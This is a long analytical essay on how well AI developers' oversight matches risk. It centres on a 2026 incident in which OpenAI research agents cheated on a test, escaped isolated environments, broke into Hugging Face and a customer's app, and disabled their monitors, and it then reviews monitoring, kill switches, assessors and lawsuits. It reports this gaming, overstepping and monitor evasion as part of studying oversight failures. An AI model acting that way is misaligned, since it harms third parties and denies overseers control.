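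None of these figures includes training or tests. OpenAI said in August that it had also been monitoring "many" of its largest reinforcement learning runs, but gave no percentage.

### From a note on a server to a break-in

The problem began in training, two months before the attack, when agents in isolated environments began leaving messages for each other on an internal server that supplied software packages. The table gives the main dates from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

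| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| **12 May** | One agent left a note asking others for a missing file | No recorded response |
| **26 May** | Agents reached the internet from an environment meant to be cut off from it | An internal team saw some of this activity at about this time |
| **26–27 June** | Agents in a hacking test took administrator control of the server | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the test need not stop |
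| **4–7 July** | Heavy activity crashed the server | Staff found the administrator-level break-in, rebuilt the server and restarted the tests |
| **8–9 July** | Agents got back online, rebuilt their message board and broke into an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud service | No recorded response |
| **10–13 July** | Agents found passwords and keys that people had left exposed online, and broke into Hugging Face | No recorded response |
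| **16–17 July** | Agents turned to OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the break-in; OpenAI, as its customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| **19 July** | Agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security tool raised an alert, and OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| **20–21 July** | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and announced it publicly |

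OpenAI began to stop the tests 54 days after the agents first reached the internet in May, and about 11 days after they got back online. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

The tests were partly monitored. OpenAI's security tools raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, and staff investigated each time. These tools look for unusual network activity, which is hard to interpret during a hacking test because the agents are supposed to be attacking something. A misalignment monitor would have read the agents' reasoning, which was often plain. One agent wrote that its attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", which would have been far more informative to a reviewer than a burst of network traffic.

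Some information also didn't pass between OpenAI's teams. The leaders who dealt with the server crash in July didn't know about the message board or understand how important the agents' communication was, although colleagues had seen some of that communication in May. The leaders fixed the weaknesses they had found and let the tests resume, and the agents were back online within a day.

The way the attack was discovered also reflects poorly on OpenAI's oversight at the time. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in three days before OpenAI's decisive alert, and that alert was about a different intrusion, into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack.

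### The scale of the attack and its cause

METR and Redwood published an independent investigation on 26 August. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI says agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

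The agents were trying to cheat on a test. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation for Redwood, says in *Brief independent investigation* that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the answers, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. OpenAI later found that its scoring system did not run the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the attack had no effect on their scores.

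An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and few employees used it. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, without the filters and other safeguards customers get. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into surrounding systems during the same test. Adding the instructions and software controls from OpenAI's public products could cut that rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI ran this experiment itself, but the result suggests that the same model was far more dangerous in the test than it would have been with customers. The test needed more monitoring than the public service to make up for the missing safeguards.

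OpenAI could also have predicted which parts of the test needed the most attention. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and the test's designers had warned that some tasks might be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. A company that could not monitor every run could have started with long attempts at the unsolved tasks.

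### What outsiders could check

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report. They had access to the agents' own records, so their account of the agents' behavior is much stronger evidence than a company's summary.

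However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the sighting in May, the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, or the alert on 19 July. Outsiders depend mainly on OpenAI's own report for those events, which are the ones that show how well people at OpenAI oversaw the tests.

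The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises that report for including almost none of the models' own words and none of the employees' reasoning. OpenAI's shorter post on the same day quoted the agents many times, which partly answers the first complaint. The second is more serious because OpenAI published what the on-call staff advised on 27 June but not why, so readers can't tell whether the staff misread the alert, followed a poor rule or lacked the authority to stop the test.

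METR and Redwood separately spent three weeks, from 21 July to 11 August, trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring. This exercise produced the 10% figure for Codex. Diario TI describes it as a pilot in which OpenAI could censor confidential details. The testers examined the system as it stood on 21 July and did not assess later improvements. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one. METR first announced that OpenAI had fixed all of them, then corrected this on 29 October.

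Regulators may have had even less access. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to the internal model that did most of the work, because OpenAI never put it on the market. METR's May 2026 risk report on four companies' internal models shows that outsiders can review such models.

### What OpenAI covered afterwards

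OpenAI first responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. It said it used the time to extend its monitoring and test the security of its research systems. The monitoring rule it adopted in August for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol would have covered the July tests.

The monitoring OpenAI announced on 29 October depends on the model. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model can use tools. For other models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, it monitors most workloads. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic, whatever the model.

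The model behind the July attack was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol and less capable than Astra, so it would probably have belonged to the class in which OpenAI monitors most workloads rather than all. The August rule fills part of that gap by requiring monitors on tests with tools. Other work on such a model could still go unmonitored, and neither announcement identifies that work.

By 18 November, OpenAI was saying that it monitored frontier models across "most" internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. This is its broadest statement, but like the March figure, it is self-reported. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), OpenAI found in October that some workloads started by its agents still ran without monitoring.

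OpenAI has also reduced its dependence on monitoring. It now thinks companies should train frontier models with no live internet access, and it uses teams of its strongest models to try to break out of its research systems. An agent that misbehaves in a test environment can do little harm before someone reads the alert if the environment really has no way out, but OpenAI already believed in July that it had such an environment.

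### The replay and the September escape

OpenAI has two pieces of evidence that the new monitors work, a reconstruction of the July attack and a live escape in September.

In the reconstruction, the alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that such an alert would have given its staff time to interrupt the agents "well before" they could reach outside services. Thirty hours before the breach was Thursday 9 July, so the security team would have had all of Friday to respond. If the escape had happened late on a Friday, they would have had much less working time.

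OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of it. OpenAI had also used lessons from the July attack to make its monitors better at recognising that kind of behaviour.

The timing also depends on what counts as the escape. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents first got back online just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before they obtained the first secrets from Hugging Face's systems. An alert 30 minutes after they got online would have come about three days before the breach. OpenAI's figure is smaller, which suggests that the replay starts from a later event, perhaps the night of 9 July, when an agent broke out of its sandbox and reached the internet. If so, agents had already been online for nearly two days when the 30 minutes began.

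Even a prompt alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. On 27 June OpenAI's staff received an alert, traced it to the right test, learned about the message board, and let the test continue. The new monitors would give staff better evidence, and OpenAI now also expects anyone who receives one of the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That rule could have stopped the test on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, if OpenAI had put the alert in its most serious category.

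The September escape is better evidence, because nobody knew in advance that it would happen. A model in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that should have been isolated, and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. In July, OpenAI had taken about 11 days to discover that its agents were online. According to Business Today, staff could investigate the September escape while the training run was still going. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

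One success can't establish a detection rate. Monitors that catch only one escape in five would still have a 20% chance of catching the first one. OpenAI's monitoring had also improved faster than its containment, which failed again two months after the attack, during the kind of training that OpenAI was watching most closely.

### When an outside firm runs the test

OpenAI has published more about its failures than most developers, but others have had similar ones. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* describes a series of reports that AI companies' agents had broken out of test environments and entered other organisations' services. It also mentions OpenAI's disclosures that its agents had hacked into or interfered with US government websites.

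Some incidents also involved outside evaluators. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI described incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face attack. When an evaluator runs a test, it can be unclear who is responsible for monitoring it. The developer supplies the model and may be able to read its reasoning, the evaluator builds the test environment and can see what leaves it, and a cloud company may own the computers.

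Suppose an evaluator asks for a version of a model that refuses fewer requests and gives it a hacking task. The developer expects attacks from that account, so it may switch off the filters or ignore the alerts. The evaluator believes its environment is sealed, so it may not check every connection. If the agent escapes, the developer sees the kind of attack it expected, and the evaluator sees a few unfamiliar addresses in a long network log. Each has only part of the evidence and could reasonably think the other is watching.

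In July the same thing happened inside a single company, where one team saw the message board and another investigated the server. Separate organisations have even less contact, and their contracts may forbid them to share data. The simplest remedy is for the developer and the evaluator to agree before the test on who will read the agent's reasoning, who will watch the network, and who can stop the run without asking permission. The developer is the natural choice to read the reasoning because it already has the tools. The evaluator should be able to stop the run because it will usually be the first to see an unexpected connection.

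The people at risk may not be party to the agreement. During OpenAI's hacking test, its agents took control of an application that a Modal customer had put online for a similar test, and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Anyone could use the application without logging in. Modal says its own platform remained secure. The customer had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test and had no way of knowing it was under way.

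### Open-weight models

Developers can't monitor an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it. As with Daybreak's restrictions, how much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind restricted ones. OpenAI predicted in August that many outside models, including open-source ones, would "soon" be able to do what its agents had done in July. "Soon" could mean three months or two years, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in restricting access.

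Suppose open-weight models take six months to match a restricted model's hacking skills, and software companies need four months to find and repair the flaws the restricted model can exploit. Defenders then finish two months before attackers get an unmonitored model with the same skills. If repairs take nine months, attackers have three months to use that model against unrepaired systems. Better monitoring of the restricted tier would not change either result, although it would catch people who misused that tier in the first six months.

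Open-weight models only partly fit the critics' claim. They have the least developer oversight of any class, but a model six months behind is less capable than GPT-6 Cyber, which has some of the strictest conditions. Expected harm depends on the number of users as well as the model's capability, and nobody knows how many people use open-weight models for attacks.

Outsiders can learn more about what the models in this class can do than in any other, because anyone can test an open-weight model and publish the results. Only invited evaluators could have tested the internal model behind the July attack. Victims and security companies can also detect an attack without knowing which model the attacker used. This is a form of monitoring, though it usually begins after the attacker has reached the target.

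### The customers who are watched most closely

The best evidence against the critics is that, among OpenAI's own customers, those with access to more capable models face more oversight. For example, GPT-6 Cyber has extra conditions that don't apply to ordinary users of weaker models.

OpenAI has also begun to monitor its customers' agents for misalignment. When it released Astra, it said it was deploying this monitoring "broadly". According to the October announcement, the system covers tool use in external deployments of models that OpenAI rates Critical for cybersecurity. Customers using less capable models don't get this extra layer, so here too the more dangerous class gets more oversight.

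On the API, OpenAI's monitoring covers requests with tools that go through the Responses interface, but not those that go through Chat Completions. It also complies with zero data retention, which can leave the monitors with less context. OpenAI's staff don't routinely review these cases, so much depends on what the customer does with an alert.

Some internal deployments have also had careful oversight. In July OpenAI saw problems with the behaviour of an unreleased model that could work on long tasks, so it withdrew employees' access and added safeguards. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi, quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it a good sign that the company had withdrawn a popular system even though doing so hurt its research. Zvi welcomed the decision but thought it a bad sign that such a step counted as good news. OpenAI was therefore watching at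 least one internal model closely in the same month that it missed the attack on Hugging Face.

### Counting only what companies disclose

The cases from 2026 are a biased sample because outsiders can count only the incidents that someone detected and then made public. Suppose one company has 10 escapes in a year, detects 8 and publishes them all. A second company has 20, detects 2 and publishes 1. The second company had twice as many escapes, but an outsider counting published incidents would think it had one-eighth as many.

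OpenAI appears in this record more than any other company, partly because it has published long reports on its failures. The available evidence doesn't show whether it had more incidents than its competitors or looked harder and disclosed more. Comparisons between classes of deployment have the same problem. An escape that damages an outside company is likely to become public because the victim has its own reasons to announce it, as Hugging Face did, whereas an agent that quietly plants an error in its developer's training data has no outside victim to report it.

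This bias affects the critics' claim in both directions. Classes with little monitoring will produce few known incidents, which makes them look safer than they are. But researchers looking for neglected deployments will find the ones that failed and may overlook unmonitored ones where nothing went wrong.

The table compares the main classes of deployment. The evidence most strongly supports the critics on OpenAI's tests before the attack and most strongly contradicts them on its most restricted customer tier. Too little is public about outside evaluations and classified work to say whether oversight matches the danger.

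| Class | Capability | Safeguards | Monitoring | Outside visibility | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary customers using Astra** | Critical for cybersecurity | Standard | Filters, plus misalignment monitoring of some tool use | Fairly high: anyone can test the product | Moderate; coverage figures come from OpenAI |
| **Approved users of GPT-6 Cyber** | Among the strongest hacking skills on offer | Reduced refusals | Strict conditions and searches across requests | Low | Good on the rules, weak on results |
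| **Fable with temporary zero data retention** | High | Standard | Each request alone | Low; the customer may keep logs | Good on the rules, weak on use |
| **OpenAI's coding agents** | Includes unreleased models | Partial | All Codex traffic, according to OpenAI in October | Low, apart from METR and Redwood's tests | Fairly strong for May to July, moderate since |
| **OpenAI's hacking tests before 20 July** | High, including an unreleased model | Deliberately reduced | Security alerts, but no misalignment monitors | Very low until the attack | Strong: OpenAI admits the gap |
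| **OpenAI's frontier training and tests since August** | Up to Critical | Often reduced | Required wherever capable models use tools | Low | Moderate: company statements and one live detection |
| **Tests run by outside firms** | Often the newest models | Often reduced | Divided between developer and evaluator | Low | Weak |
| **Classified government use** | High | Set partly by contract | OpenAI's safeguards and cleared staff | Very low | Weak |
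| **Downloaded open-weight models** | Behind the restricted models by a disputed margin | Users can remove them | None by the developer | High for capability, very low for use | Strong on the lack of monitoring, weak on harm |

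## How tiers are enforced

Rules for a tier restrain a developer only if someone can notice a breach, has the power to end it, and is willing to do so even when it hurts their own interests. Few enforcers meet all three conditions. The developer sees most of what its models do and can stop a job in under a minute, but every delay costs it money. Outside assessors see a selected part of what the models do and can publish what they find. Regulators and courts can impose penalties, but usually months after the breach and on evidence they have to get from the company.

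### Reviews and stop controls inside OpenAI

OpenAI can intervene when a model moves from one stage to the next and while a job is running. Staff review a model's safety before it goes from research to internal deployment, and again before people outside the company get access. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, leadership can reject the safeguards that the Safety Advisory Group recommends, so the people who examine the evidence most closely don't make the final decision.

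ITPro reports that OpenAI decided at the final stage not to release its next Astra model because the agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks. Staff may go on using a model that has been held back unless the company also withdraws their access, as OpenAI did with a different model in July.

Between reviews, OpenAI relies on Control Room, the central service that can halt a research job. It acts on the inference engines, the software that runs the models. Raj explains that OpenAI chose this layer because research code is scattered across many teams and changes often, while the engines share a small amount of uniform code.

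This choice also makes the control harder for an agent to remove. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An agent that can edit its own job's code might delete a check there, but it would need much wider access to change the engines. Such access is possible, since agents took administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters in July.

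The 35-second limit comes from a cache. Checking every request with Control Room would be slow, so an engine stores a job's permission to run for a short time. A job that loses its permission can continue until the stored copy expires. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

Stopping the model's output doesn't stop everything the job has started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying research process may keep running after it loses access to the model. Suppose an agent has written a short program that copies files to an outside server. The program runs without the model, so it can finish copying after Control Room cuts the agent off. Only a network barrier or someone shutting down the machine would prevent that.

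The system was still incomplete when OpenAI announced it. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, says that the rule blocking all requests if Control Room fails already applied to research on frontier models and would extend to other research within days. OpenAI also keeps checking for models running outside the system, which is sensible because a job that never registers has no identification number that could be used to cancel it.

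CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room, the number of jobs it has stopped, or how many of those stops were false alarms. The last two figures would show whether staff use the control in doubtful cases. If a company had stopped three jobs in a year, all correctly, its staff might be waiting too long to intervene.

OpenAI also plans to require a monitoring safety case for each category of workload, and to end workloads that fall short. For hacking tests with reduced safeguards, the case might have to show that a misalignment monitor runs on every task, what share of planted escapes it catches, and how fast someone responds. The July tests would not have met the first of these requirements.

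This would be stronger than a review at each stage because it would apply to dangerous work that never leads to a release. But it is still a plan, and OpenAI itself would judge each case.

Enforcement has already placed a considerable burden on OpenAI, including the 11-day pause after the September escape. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing needed during development at 20% and forecasts longer waits between releases. The Chinese news site ITHome reports that OpenAI accepts that safety cases will slow its releases. A company that takes on these burdens is doing more than advertising, but they also give its managers a reason to narrow the controls once public attention fades.

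### What the outside assessors may examine

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The table combines ITPro's description of their work with the limits reported in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
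|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against their developer, and whether the safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and chooses which staff Apollo can speak to |
| **Goodfire** | What happens inside models during training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; "deep access" has no published definition |
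| **METR** | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October |
| **Transluce** | OpenAI's alignment tests on trained models, and what they miss | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |

The agreements clearly improve on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which three outsiders spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Apollo will have four months, and it will also see intervention records, which show when OpenAI's staff stepped in, and can compare them with the behaviour the monitors flagged.

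The limits matter most where OpenAI's interests and the assessor's differ. Suppose Apollo suspects that the monitors miss a kind of deception, and the engineer who knows most about it has privately complained that managers ignored her. If OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo meets, Apollo may never hear from her. This could happen even if nobody meant to hide anything, because a manager might just pick colleagues who are well informed and agreeable.

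Some restrictions are reasonable, given the risks to trade secrets and security, but a reader of the final report can't tell whether a redaction protects security or OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and handling publication. These protocols will be most useful if assessors can say publicly that OpenAI refused them something, even when they can't say what it was.

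In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to admit embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what he pledged. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do any of this.

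METR proposed in October that independent researchers should ideally be able to use the company's code and infrastructure, including the training code, much as an employee studying the same question would. With this fuller access, an assessor could plant a test case and watch what the monitors do. An assessor who has only documents and approved interviews depends on OpenAI's account of such tests.

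Mother Jones is right that these are not fully independent investigations, though its parent organisation is suing OpenAI and it presents the arrangement as unfavourably as possible. An assessor can still learn a lot under imperfect terms. For example, METR and Redwood found the gap in Codex coverage even though OpenAI could censor confidential details. The value of the new assessments will depend on whether they produce findings as awkward as that one.

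An assessor that relies on a developer's fees may also lose future work if it publishes a harsh report. METR has in the past declined payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. A developer may still respond to a harsh report by withdrawing the access that an unpaid assessor needs for its evaluations.

The assessors' announced role is to examine and report, while OpenAI decides whether to halt a run. If METR concluded that the largest training run was unsafe, it could tell OpenAI and later the public, but the run would continue unless OpenAI stopped it. A regulator, a customer or the board could act on the report if it appeared in time.

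Anthropic's pledge came first, and it was more ambitious because it promised employee-level access from the start. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the pledge on 12 September in an essay that also called on AI companies to coordinate the pace of their work. A METR researcher had already tested Anthropic's internal monitoring, so the company had some experience of admitting critics. A fair comparison with OpenAI's pilot would need the same details from Anthropic: who chooses the interviewees, what the company may withhold and what the evaluators may publish.

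### The White House accord

OpenAI says the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

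An agreement without penalties can still have some effect. It gives employees and directors a written promise to point to, and a company that refuses to appoint an auditor will have to explain why its competitors have one. All the signatories also accept the same kind of burden, which eases their fear of falling behind one another. But the government can't fine a company that appoints a friendly auditor or ignores a critical one. The president has also spoken against restraining AI, so a company may doubt that he would criticise it for moving too fast.

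Mowshowitz thinks the pilot plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the accord, and notes that OpenAI's announcement mentions the accord but not Altman's earlier pledge. If the pilot does meet them, the accord has given OpenAI an easier standard than the pledge did. Altman's promise of employee-level access is fairly definite and outsiders can check it, while the accord's "independent assessments" could mean anything from a resident inspector to a review of documents.

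### The European Commission and the state laws

The European Commission has far stronger formal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a provider to reduce a serious risk. As a last resort, it can restrict a model or take it off the European market.

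The maximum fine for these providers is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore owe up to €300 million, enough to affect its decisions. Enforcement also carries risks for the Commission, because a developer might release its models later in Europe or not at all, and the US government may treat a large fine on an American company as a trade dispute.

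The Commission's first steps were mostly guidance. In July 2025 it published guidelines and received the code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. The Commission's main weakness is that it may not have authority over models that a company uses only internally.

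California's frontier AI law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect them. New York's law, which takes effect in January, will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.01% of a year's sales for a developer with revenue of $10 billion, so fines of this size deter violations mainly through the publicity they bring.

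A large developer also breaks California's law if it fails to follow its published safety framework. This lets the state enforce a company's own promises, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the California and European rules, covers externally deployed models. It covers internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. That wording could include an agent that disables its monitor, but it less clearly includes an employee who misuses an internal model.

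States can learn about breaches from incident reports, the confidential summaries of internal risk, and employees. California's law protects certain staff who report a serious danger, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. Before the July attack, an employee who understood the agents' messages might have been the state's only chance of an early warning.

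Audits would give states another source of evidence. Illinois will require them from 2028, and California is to have a registry of auditors. A registry can exclude unqualified firms, but it won't by itself settle who pays the auditor or whether the auditor may test a system directly. AI also changes quickly, so the models auditors examine in 2028 may have little in common with those that escaped in 2026.

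### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws much older than the state's AI legislation. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that harms a community or a large number of people.

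The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state says OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately leaves them out when it experiments, and that it told the public these experiments were strictly controlled. The complaint calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", but no court has ruled on any of the state's allegations.

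IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that Bonta's figure of 80 incidents comes from OpenAI, which told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been as minor as an agent reaching a website it should not have.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct misaligned behaviour since July. He said it had published technical and independent reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI developer had found.

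The last point has some force, because Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. But TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was also examining Anthropic. Other developers' failures also wouldn't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate. They would be more relevant to whether the attack was foreseeable, and might help the state on that question, since a widespread problem is easier to foresee.

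**State investigations.** California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the complaint accuses the company of responding with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state's description is accurate, its office had seen less of OpenAI's systems under subpoena than three visiting researchers saw in six days.

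The suit could change that, because a court can order a reluctant party to hand over documents and make employees testify under oath. Those employees might explain why OpenAI let the hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June, which the company's report left out. But the process is slow, and OpenAI may persuade the judge to keep sensitive evidence from the public.

Bonta wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the orders would require monitoring systems and secure test environments. OpenAI would then have to obey a judge on matters it now decides for itself. The judge would need expert help to decide what counts as adequate monitoring, and a detailed order might be out of date within months.

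The financial penalties look small by comparison. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted differently, for example by the number of misleading statements or the number of people who received them.

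The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. California therefore has a strong reason not to drive the industry away, which makes its suit against OpenAI more surprising and perhaps more credible as a threat.

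A year earlier, Bonta had used a different kind of leverage over OpenAI, which wanted to reorganise its business. Because a charity controlled the company, he could investigate the plan. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General's Office says he secured concessions that safety would be a priority and that OpenAI would stay in California. He could ask for these before the reorganisation went ahead, but now he has to prove in court that the company did something wrong.

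Other states and private groups are also involved. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a group of 15 states that want answers about the attack. Four days before Bonta sued, several nonprofit groups filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which seeks court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. Private groups don't depend on the industry's taxes, but this law requires them, unlike the state, to show that they lost money or property because of the conduct.

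All these cases depend heavily on developers' own disclosures. The Associated Press reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's admission that its agents had disabled monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A developer that investigated its systems less carefully, or published less, would have given the state less evidence, and a developer's lawyers may now advise it to do so.

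The state could reduce this danger by being more lenient with companies that report problems promptly and by making concealment a separate offence. Aviation regulators have long protected some voluntary reports of mistakes for the same reason. But if the state never acted on what companies admitted, they could use disclosure to avoid responsibility.

### Can a company be trusted to keep its own rules?

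Critics of self-regulation can point to Anthropic, which dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge appeared in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safeguards to what its models can do, but not in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

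Under the new condition, Anthropic is most likely to pause when it has the least to lose by pausing, because a company far ahead can stop for a month and still be first. In a close race, companies have the most reason to cut corners, but nobody has a significant lead, so the condition for pausing may never be met. The old pledge would have bound Anthropic even in a close race.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that pausing alone might make the world less safe. If the most careful developer stops for six months and the others continue, a less careful company will have the strongest model. This argument is sound if competitors would continue and if leading gives the careful company some influence over them. It is much weaker if several companies would pause once one did, and it also gives every company an excuse not to pause.

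Monitoring creates the same pressure in a milder form. If monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed for a 100-day training run, and the company has no computing to spare, the run will take 120 days. A competitor that skips the monitoring would finish the same run almost three weeks earlier. A company may tolerate that delay once, but if it loses three weeks on every model, its investors and researchers will repeatedly demand an exception.

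Companies have behaved better since February than this argument would lead one to expect. OpenAI twice interrupted training on important models in a very competitive year, and withheld a model it had planned to sell. Competition also raised standards in September, when Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators led Altman to make the same promise within hours. But the public was paying close attention each time, and OpenAI's pilot then delivered less than Altman had promised. Anthropic also softened its retention rule under pressure from customers and a competitor.

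Law can make it harder for a developer to relax its own safety rules quietly. California requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days, though the developer may still weaken the framework. A stronger rule would require a company to get someone else's agreement before restarting work that its own controls had stopped. OpenAI could adopt this voluntarily by letting METR or another assessor decide whether a category of workload had met its safety case. OpenAI would lose some control over its timetable, and the assessor would have to accept blame for a wrong decision.

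### When enforcement moves the work elsewhere

Strict enforcement in one tier can also push activity into another. For example, attackers may switch services when a provider tightens only one of them. Within an AI developer, if Control Room stops a researcher's job, the researcher might run the same experiment on a machine outside the system, or describe it as a kind of work with easier requirements. OpenAI's search for unregistered models addresses the first workaround. Having a separate safety case for each category could make the second more tempting, because the researcher would benefit from choosing the category with the weakest requirements.

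Strict rules on release can similarly prolong internal use, because a developer that faces penalties for selling a risky model but few for using it may keep the model for its own research. California could also lose developers to states with lighter rules, which helps explain why Bonta wanted a promise that OpenAI would stay.

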